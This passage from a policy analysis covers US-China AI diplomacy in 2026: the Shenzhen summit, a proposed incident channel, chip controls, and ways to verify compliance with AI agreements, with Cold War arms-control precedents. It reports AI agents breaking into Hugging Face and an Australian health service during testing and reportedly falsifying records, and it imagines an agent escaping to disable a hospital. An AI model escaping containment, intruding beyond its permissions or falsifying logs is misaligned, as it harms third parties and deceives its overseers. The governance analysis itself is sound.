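The American and Chinese accounts differ much more over the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. Bessent described the result to the television channel CNBC the next day, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him at length. He gave three versions of the same understanding:

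- People should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version is much broader than the other two. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would violate the first, but an army could say that one truck is not a major action. Even the first version does not define "involved." An officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour because a computer recommends them is involved, though he may be deciding very little.

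Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the "safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's proposal, does not report that Trump accepted it, and does not mention military decisions.

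Xi's sentence and Bessent's understanding would require different things. Xi's sentence covers civilian AI, so a commercial agent that its developer could no longer stop would violate it but not Bessent's understanding. On the other hand, a general could claim that a weapon that picks its own targets is under human control because he can recall it, but that might not satisfy Bessent.

Readers can infer little from the word "safety" here, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the same remark using the phrase "security risks".

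Trump gave a third description at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global AI regulation on 19 November. A deal between the two leaders might still be consistent with that position, since it would leave out other countries and the UN.

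According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work. The best public evidence for it is therefore a television interview with Bessent, a member of one delegation. He may well have reported the conversation accurately, since official summaries leave things out and China had accepted something similar about nuclear weapons in Lima. But the Shenzhen meeting did not produce a published sentence that each government could hold the other to, as the narrow Lima statement did.

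### The round due in November

Officials were also supposed to hold the next round of the dialogue in November. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found neither subject in China's public summary of the plans. By 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, the governments had still not announced a date.

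Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, with Bessent in the room, and the governments may count that as the promised round of talks. But neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor the public remarks of Trump and Bessent mention a separate session of officials. As of early December, there is no published sign of such a session, or of a joint text, an exchange of testing methods or a list of contacts. Officials may have met privately. If they didn't, their next obvious chance is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again.

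### What the incident channel still lacks

Before using the channel, a government would have to decide whether an event was serious enough, and experts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

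In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have.

A low threshold for sending warnings is better at preventing misunderstandings, because the victim may discover the intrusion long before anyone knows how much harm it did. But it also means more warnings, and a rival learns something about the sender's models from each one. One compromise would be to send a short, early notice of any unauthorised access to the other country's government or infrastructure systems, and give details later only if the harm turned out to be serious.

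Triolo thought that the channel would also need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Without them, a call might reach a diplomat who can't tell a harmless fault from a spreading attack. The American testing centre is an obvious place for these staff, but it has a small budget and no permanent leader. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that in the most serious cases, such as interference with the systems that control nuclear weapons, the message should go quickly to the countries' leaders.

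*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published by Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues more broadly that leaders who endorse a dialogue will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. Events since September fit that description. The presidents have endorsed the channel, but neither government has publicly named an office to run it.

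The third gap is in what companies must report. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within an hour if they run critical infrastructure. That helps the government learn about damage in China, but may not make a Chinese developer report damage its own agent has caused abroad. In the United States, California requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The White House accord on AI is voluntary.

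### If an AI agent disabled a hospital

Suppose an American company is training an agent to find flaws in software. The agent escapes from its test network, breaks into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu and shuts down the system that delivers laboratory results. It is 2 a.m. in Chengdu and 10 a.m. the previous day in San Francisco.

Hospital staff notice first. Doctors can't see blood test results, and the emergency department starts sending ambulances elsewhere. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, it must report the incident within an hour, so the Chinese authorities could know by three o'clock. Their investigators soon trace the intrusion to rented servers in Virginia, but they can't yet tell whether it was an accident or an American attack.

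The company's engineers might see strange traffic and stop the training run without finding out what was at the other end. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. With a similar delay here, Chinese officials would go a week without an explanation for an attack on a hospital.

Once the company understands what happened, it has to decide whom to tell. If nobody in Chengdu has been killed or injured, Californian law may not require a report. If it does, the report may go to a state office. That office would have to pass it to Washington, where someone would have to recognise that it belongs in the channel with China. Even if the company follows every rule, the White House could hear the news from Beijing first.

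With a working channel, either government could start the conversation. A Chinese duty officer could ask whether the servers belonged to an American project without accusing anyone, and the American officer could make companies check. If the Americans found the cause first, a useful opening message would tell the Chinese:

- when the agent was active and which servers it used
- whether the company has stopped it, and whether copies might still be running
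- how the hospital can remove it and restore the system
- that no American agency ordered the operation
- what the Americans don't yet know, and when they will call again.

Chinese investigators could immediately check the list of servers against the hospital's records. A match would show that the Americans had found the source, but not that the intrusion was an accident, because a government that had ordered it could supply the same list and the same denial.

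Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* before the Shenzhen summit. He thought a hotline would help, but that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The company's training records would be stronger evidence, since they might show that the hospital was never a target. But they would also show China how an American company trains its hacking agents, so Washington would hesitate to hand them over. If the agent had falsified its records, as the Hugging Face agents reportedly did, those records might mislead everyone.

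The first call therefore can't settle the matter, but it can give the hospital instructions that work and give Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating. These benefits are modest, but they may be the most important ones in the first hours. A hospital in Nairobi would get neither, because the channel includes only the United States and China.

### Chips, copying and the American lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The interim rule increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't buy at home. Mint also reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council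 had directed and written the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is also supposed to build trust with China over AI incidents.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. One possible countermeasure, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, was resuming its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States, which China had suspended only until late November.

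An incident channel is still possible. A government can warn its rival about an escaped agent without selling it chips. Bessent made much the same argument about military decisions, saying that keeping a person involved had "nothing to do with competition". The summit is some evidence for his view, since Xi received Trump warmly and raised AI risks despite the new rule.

But the controls could still discourage honest warnings. If a Chinese developer secretly rents American chips in a third country and loses control of a model there, a full report would have to include where the model was running. That could expose the arrangement and end the developer's access to the chips. The two governments could promise not to use incident reports to enforce chip controls, as aviation authorities sometimes protect pilots who report their own mistakes. Washington would find that hard to accept, because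 it would mean ignoring evidence of the chip use it is trying to stop.

Access to models causes a similar problem. American agencies accused Chinese developers in September of copying American models, and foreign access to Anthropic's models was suspended in June 2026. The issues that Brookings says the two sides still need to address include China's access to American models, the treatment of open models, and the relationship between the dialogue and chip controls. An American official who believes that China copies whatever it can access will be reluctant to let Chinese testers examine a new model closely, even for a safety test.

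Bessent said on 20 November that American developers needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. A lead helps against such attacks because defenders with better models can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. It helps much less with accidents. A larger American lead would not have prevented OpenAI's own systems from breaking into Hugging Face and the Australian health service, and it might have made those break-ins worse if OpenAI had gained it by testing more powerful agents with the same weak barriers.

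An American lead can also make Washington more willing to talk. Chan thought that Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him more room to approve discussions with China. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. China can accept those terms for a warning channel, which requires little of it, but has much less reason to accept them for limits on its own models.

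### What rivals could study together

The two governments could also cooperate on research. Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which kinds of safety research would be least dangerous to share. They considered whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

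Bucknall and colleagues picked out two of the areas they examined as suitable for cooperation: methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols for handling AI responsibly. A protocol might set out how to isolate a model during a test, or what information to include in an incident report. Two rivals can write such a protocol without showing each other a model, and reading it doesn't help either of them build a better weapon.

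Other safety work is harder to share because it also makes AI more useful. Safety researchers who wanted models to do what people intended helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers. The method also helped turn language models into successful commercial products. Research on making agents more reliable could likewise improve both safety and usefulness, and military planners might value it as much as safety researchers do.

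Tests for dangerous capabilities carry a different risk. If American scientists write questions to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the questions may reveal which steps are difficult and how to get past them. A test of hacking skills can also be used to train a model to hack better. So Bessent's plan to exchange best practices on testing could be fairly safe or quite dangerous, depending on what the officials share. They could compare how many attempts they give a model, how they check for cheating and when they call in human experts, but they should not share the most sensitive questions.

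This is a useful way to choose topics, but it deals only with technical risks, and governments may refuse safe projects for political reasons. A US senator might object to American scientists working with Chinese ones on AI even if the subject was a reporting form rather than a model. Officials can, however, defend Bucknall and colleagues' two areas in public, because each side could show exactly what it had shared.

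### How much more the relationship can bear

This record may encourage supporters of narrow security agreements. Trump dislikes international regulation and wants to win the AI race, yet he agreed to a dialogue, a warning channel and, by his own account, joint guardrails. Neither the chip rule nor a spying scandal at Nvidia, the leading American chipmaker, stopped the Shenzhen meeting. This suggests that a shared danger can keep governments talking even when they distrust each other. Sisson thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

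Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, is more doubtful. He said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each has something to lose from a wider bargain. McGuire still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University similarly warned that summit diplomacy was unlikely to change the relationship substantively.

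The record so far fits McGuire's view slightly better. Between May and November the presidents met three times, and the list of subjects grew from a dialogue to warnings and military decisions. But nobody has publicly settled what counts as an incident, who answers the telephone or what a person must do to be "involved" in a military decision. Neither country would lose its lead by settling these questions, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why they remain open. Officials may have had too little time since September.

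The subjects on which Trump and Xi made progress also don't quite fit the security-first argument. Its supporters expect rivals to unite most easily against terrorists and criminals. The risk of AI-assisted biological weapons was among the shared concerns before Shenzhen, but the commitments the leaders publicised were about incidents and human control. The risk of accidents and misunderstandings seems to have done at least as much as a common enemy to bring them together.

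A few small steps in 2027 would help show whether McGuire is right. The two governments could name the offices at each end of the channel, agree on a one-page warning form and hold a practice call about an imaginary accident. If they can't do even this, their cooperation has probably reached its limit. Otherwise, they could try something harder, such as requiring their companies to report escaped agents within a day.

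## Whether compliance can be checked without giving away secrets

The United States and China could name contacts for an incident channel, or hold a practice call, without inspecting anything. Most other agreements would require each government to give something up, and each would want proof that its rival had done the same. Much of that proof is in laboratories and data centres, where both countries keep secrets from each other.

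### Why governments turn inspectors away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. In theory, the two sides could agree to whatever result an arms race would produce and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but this leaves open why states often refuse to prove they are keeping their word by letting inspectors in.

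Coe and Vaynman think the problem with inspections is that they reveal too much. Someone who visits a military base to check for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and their model then predicts that there will be no agreement.

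A simplified version of the model shows how this can happen. Suppose a state is considering a secret weapons project that costs 1 and has a 20% chance of succeeding this year. Success would be worth 40 to the state, net of its punishment for cheating. Its rival offers concessions worth 10 for as long as the state complies. Cheating would therefore gain the state an average of 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7.

If the secret project succeeds, the new weapons soon become obvious and the cheating state loses the concessions. It also loses them if the project fails and the rival detects it. If the chance of detection is *t*, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 10. This exceeds 7 when *t* is above 62.5%, so the rival needs at least that chance of catching a secret project.

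If inspections with a detection rate above 80% would reveal enough to make an attack tempting, the two states can still agree on any rate between 62.5% and 80%. But if better technology raises the project's chance of success to 25%, cheating gains 9 and the minimum detection rate rises to about 87%. That is above the 80% limit, so an agreement is impossible, although neither state has become more hostile. Agreements on AI could become harder to reach in this way, because each year developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, and a secret project could finish sooner.

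In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. This counts against sceptics' view that distrust alone rules out a treaty on AI. But Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors with enough access can be certain of catching a cheat. An inspector who entered every room of a data centre might still be unable to tell what the machines were doing, so governments have to worry about whether inspectors would learn enough as well as about what secrets they might learn.

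False alarms are another difficulty. The basic model excludes them, but Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, because a state might comply and be punished anyway. That is a serious risk with AI, where the evidence is likely to be ambiguous.

The great powers' negotiations between the world wars show this trade-off. The powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. Aircraft were left unlimited because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have shown which they were making. Britain resisted such inspections partly because it did not want other countries to learn that its stocks of war material had become dangerously low.

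AI resembles battleships in that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, but it also resembles aircraft because the same chips have many civilian uses. The finished model is only a file. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states may want to limit a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology.

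Inspections would also be riskier for some countries than for others. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be less risky for a state with a free press and privately owned sites, since outsiders already know a good deal about it. By that reasoning, China would reveal more than the United States by opening its data centres on equal terms. However, American companies also have plenty of secrets, and their data centres may hold government work.

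Domestic politics may matter as well as the trade-off. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Negotiators may therefore have to wait for the right political moment as well as the right technology.

### Four agreements compared

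The table applies the trade-off to four agreements that governments or campaigners have proposed.

| Agreement | What outsiders must observe | Secrets this could reveal | Do the tools exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whether a government reports serious incidents promptly and honestly | What its models can do and how its defences failed | Yes for sending warnings, but outsiders may never learn of an incident that a government hides |
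| Pledge to protect model weights | Whether companies keep up the agreed defences | Where the weights are and how the defences work | Partly: security audits exist, but a rival's audit could help a thief |
| Ban on certain uses | What people and AI agents do with a model, including in private | Users' data, and military or intelligence operations | Mostly no: outsiders can test public products and investigate attacks afterwards |
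| Limit on training compute | Where the chips are and what they are calculating | Data centre locations, customers' work, training methods and model weights | Partly: inspectors could count chips now, but checking the calculations needs more research |

An incident channel offers almost nothing to inspect. If China sends no warnings for a year, the United States can't tell whether China had no incidents or failed to report one. It might later learn of an unreported incident from a victim, a journalist or an employee, and fear of being found out this way is the main reason to report honestly.

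A pledge to protect model weights is hard to check without revealing sensitive information. A company would normally show an auditor where it keeps the weights, who can access them and which weaknesses it has yet to fix. The auditor's report would therefore be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that tells the other side only whether a state is complying. This could work for model weights, because a rival needs only the verdict. But both governments would have to believe that the monitor was impartial and had no spies on its staff. They have reason to worry, since the United States reportedly used UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence.

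### Questions a full check must answer

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how governments might check compliance with rules on large AI projects. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts, concentrating on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. RAND, where three of the five authors worked, published the study as a working paper before formal peer review.

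Under their plan, companies would declare which large computer clusters they own and what they use them for. Much of this would go through technology that lets a checker test a claim without seeing a company's model or data. The checker would then need to answer four questions:

1. Did the company really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared computers do any other large jobs?
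4. Are there any large clusters that nobody declared?

A cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors would catch a violation 90% of the time on the first three questions but only 30% of the time on the last, the whole system would catch cheats only about 30% of the time. Better tests in known data centres would not help much while hidden data centres remained.

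For this reason Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which would address all four questions in a different way. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But the failures may be related, because three of the six layers rely on what people know or reveal, and a government that keeps its staff silent could weaken all three.

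### The six layers

Security features inside the AI chips would give checkers the clearest view. One, secure boot, lets a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the code, data and model in each job. Another, Confidential Computing, could let a checker run an agreed test on a model and receive only a pass or fail. Nvidia and other companies already offer versions of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

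That was a trial among willing partners, but existing chips would probably not withstand attacks by a hostile state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion, so they see chip features mainly as a longer-term option. The theory of the trade-off assumes that monitoring costs little, which might not be true here.

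Network taps would avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the AI chips. They would copy a random sample of the data that chips or servers exchange, and a checker would compare the sample with what the company had declared. Both governments could examine the taps beforehand, and technicians could fit some versions to existing data centres. The weaker versions, which sit between servers, capture only part of the traffic. Manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware next to each chip to capture all of it. Even between servers, one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such data that a cluster did only the declared work.

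Sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have secured. They would then estimate how much computing all the declared work should have taken and compare that with the sensor readings. The sensors could be simple, but precise checks might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. The estimates would also be rough, because AI chips run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the job.

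Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them relatively ready to use. Employees could confidentially see some of their employer's declarations and would regularly meet inspectors in person. Those who reported a false claim would receive protection or financial rewards. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for an early version of Gemini. But a government might choose a small, loyal team for a secret project, and teams will shrink as AI does more of the work.

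Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their accounts. Interviews are cheap and many inspection systems have used them, but nobody knows how well they would work against people who had agreed to lie. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

The last layer of verification is national intelligence services, which already exist and don't need permission from the country they watch. A third country can't easily check what they claim, but a small state might still trust American spies to watch China and Chinese spies to watch the United States, since each has a strong motive to catch the other.

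Baker and colleagues describe how ready each verification method is, mostly without giving dates. Whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but their reliability is the hardest to estimate. The chip features, taps and sensors would probably be open to cheating until researchers made substantial progress and other experts had tried hard to break them.

### Inspectors and cameras

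The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the draft treaty, had already studied how governments might check compliance with one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that inspectors could start locating AI chips at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed. Most other methods in their study needed years of research.

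Scher and Thiergart remained hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. If a chip can't report its own location securely, an inspector can go and look at it. This makes an early agreement technically possible, but it has the drawback that Coe and Vaynman describe, because governments that want an agreement sooner will have to give inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, so their optimism is not evidence that Washington or Beijing would accept such visits.

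Some checks could reveal less. A chip might show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in several countries. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner would not have to reveal which building the chip is in. The method relies on a secret key inside the chip, which engineers would have to protect from a government that has physical possession of the chip.

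Scher and Thiergart also like the idea of limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The group could still answer users, because a page of text takes up only a few kilobytes. It would be poor at joining a large training run, in which groups of chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of updates takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code.

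This would separate training from ordinary use better than many other methods, and would require only modest changes to existing equipment. But it would reveal little about what people used the model for, and companies might object that slow connections interfere with legitimate work.

### A device both sides could trust

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes another proposal, which would put a second processor beside each AI chip. This processor would check what the chip is doing and could prove claims about it without exposing the owner's secrets. A secure enclosure would protect both, and could disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

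The United States would not trust a Chinese device on China's word, nor would China trust an American one on the United States' word. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from both sides could review an existing design, or develop a new one together and justify every choice. If that required too much cooperation, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would work only when both processors produced the same result. Each country would then have to trust only its own processor, although both would still rely on a shared enclosure. In Aarne and Petrie's example, using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%, which they think buyers could afford.

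Governments would also have to watch the factories. Each side could station staff there, and inspectors could take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, the chance of finding at least one of *n* faulty devices would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 63% if 1,000 devices are faulty, but only about 10% if 100 are.

Such sampling works best against large violations. A secret training project would need many compromised devices, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device could be enough to let a powerful model escape the system, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of picking it. Sampling is therefore better for verifying limits on training than for protecting model weights, although protecting weights is usually the less controversial aim.

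Some versions could also block forbidden work. A treaty's supporters would welcome automatic enforcement, but governments might fear that a rival could switch off their computers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Even so, a device that only reports violations should be much easier to accept than one that can stop them.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the device in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed such devices among the methods that need more research, along with on-chip meters that count calculations, methods for proving how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. The estimate may still have been reasonable, because it covered how long the engineering would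 take, not how soon anyone would pay for it. Baker and colleagues found that funders granted $4.1 million for research on these devices in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for hardware methods more generally.

Researchers have since proposed more detailed designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a June 2026 conference paper, describes a gateway that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides could check it later. The design is an outline, and engineers would still have to build the gateway and try to break it. The paper also doesn't address whether the declared work obeys the rules, so the gateway would do only part of what checking compliance requires.

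Legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may be harder to solve than the technical ones, and they could determine whether compliance can be checked. Even a perfect sensor is useless if a legislature won't let foreigners install it, or if the company that owns the building successfully sues to have it removed. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey of ways to check and enforce AI agreements, leaves out these problems and covers only technical feasibility.

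### What nobody can yet check reliably

Finding hidden data centres is still unsolved. Satellite images, public records and inspections of suspicious sites can help, but an inspector who finds nothing in one building has learned little about the rest of the country. Baker and colleagues would therefore track chips from the factory onwards, as would Scher and Thiergart. Few companies can make advanced chips, so there are far fewer places to watch.

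Tracking would work better for new chips than for the millions already sold, because inspectors would have to find the older chips and establish who owns them, sometimes years after the sale. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think governments may need to monitor even fairly small data centres. That would mean more inspections of businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

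Checking how people use a model after training is harder still. The same model can help a company repair its software or help a spy break into someone else's, depending on the instructions it receives. Those instructions may contain medical records, business plans or state secrets. Outsiders can test a public chatbot, but they can't see what a company or an army does with its own copy.

A harmful use may also need very little computing. Baker and colleagues designed their system for large projects, and only its chip features and network taps might reveal what someone did with a powerful model on a small scale. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in a secure data centre and monitoring everything the model does there. This is promising for models whose weights companies keep private, but it does nothing about open-weight models.

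Margins of error cause trouble even in known data centres. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips and checkers can account for 95% of its computing. The missing 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about five days at half their maximum 16-bit speed. Enforcing a ceiling that low would require much more precise checks than Baker and colleagues had in mind. A higher ceiling would be easier to check but would also allow more capable models.

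Secure hardware could show that a company tested the right model and reported the true score, but not whether the test was good. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

### Which agreements are easiest to check

Some security agreements are easier to check than a limit on AI development, mainly because governments have less reason to break them. A government that promises to guard its own model weights or keep its models from terrorists has little temptation to cheat, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, so a rival can accept weaker evidence, such as published rules and occasional audit summaries. The rival would want far stronger proof that nobody was secretly training a better model.

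Other security agreements are harder to check than almost any safety agreement. If the United States and China promised not to steal each other's model weights, the people breaking the promise would be intelligence officers, whose work is secret. A promise not to use AI against power grids would also be hard to check, because although an attack may become obvious, the preparations could involve only a small team and a few computers. A large training run is easier to detect because it needs chips, buildings and electricity.

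Safety agreements also vary in how easily they can be checked without exposing secrets. Inspectors could watch a company demonstrate that it can shut down a model, or look at how it isolates an agent during a test, without learning anything a thief could use. Confirming that a company had stopped all research on recursive self-improvement would be much harder, because the proof would be in the company's most valuable files.

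The difficulty of checking compliance is another reason for a first agreement to cover incident warnings and protection against terrorists, which governments already have reasons to want. Shutdown tests would also be suitable, because companies can demonstrate them without revealing much. A limit on very large training runs would be moderately suitable, because governments would be strongly tempted to break it but would find it difficult to hide all the equipment.

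Better security could also make later checks harder, because foreign spies who cannot get at a company's models will have more trouble finding out whether a rival is breaking a treaty. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but point out that some of the secure software needed to check AI projects would also help to protect model weights. Governments that paid for this software to prevent theft would already have part of what a later limit on training would require. They would need to plan for inspections from the start, because replacing millions of unsuitable chips is expensive.

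## What arms control and the military AI talks show

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now, and for most of the Cold War neither let inspectors near its weapons. They still signed more than a dozen agreements on weapons and military conduct. People who want an AI agreement often cite these as models, but the agreements differed greatly in their aims and results.

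### Talking to an enemy

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a message offering a way to end the crisis. It took about 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The Soviet ambassador there sent his reports home by Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. The delays alarmed both governments, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line.

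The hotline was a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone because writing gave leaders time to think and translators time to translate accurately. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Neither needed inspectors to check this, because operators sent test messages every hour and would soon notice if the other end stopped responding.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to investigate. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were in the air, since the Soviet navy might see them without knowing their purpose. An AI incident channel would serve much the same function if an escaped American AI agent turned up in a Chinese network.

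But a hotline works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Some Chinese experts have also argued that safety arrangements encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer to China by making it less risky to do so. China could raise the same objection to an AI channel if American companies kept testing dangerous agents carelessly and relied on warnings to ease tensions.

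The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by also regulating behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Each navy also had to give mariners three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea.

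This agreement involved no inspections either. Each navy recorded what it saw and raised complaints through naval attachés, and officers from both sides met every year, with little publicity, to discuss them. Serious incidents became rarer, though the agreement couldn't stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

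The hotline and the naval agreement show that rivals can agree on how to communicate and behave while they go on competing, since neither agreement removed any missiles or ships. An AI version of the naval rules might require developers to keep AI agents they are testing out of other countries' networks, and to give notice before a large hacking exercise. It would be harder to apply because investigators may need days to find out who launched an AI agent, whereas a warship flies a flag and its captain answers to an admiral.

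### Denying a weapon to everyone else

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of 1964, five countries had tested them. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to be less safe if many more countries had the weapons, and in 1967 they put forward identical drafts of what became the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty opened for signature in 1968.

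The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats countries unequally. The five that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must not help others to get them. All other members agree not to have any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they don't divert nuclear material to make bombs. In return, every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all of them, including the five, promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

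Inspections have worked best where governments declared their nuclear material. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium didn't match its declaration. But in the 1980s they missed Iraq's secret programme, partly because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Detection also didn't stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

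Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but South Africa dismantled its bombs and then signed it. The treaty isn't the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since American allies also had American protection, but it is still probably the best example of rivals working together to keep a dangerous technology from others.

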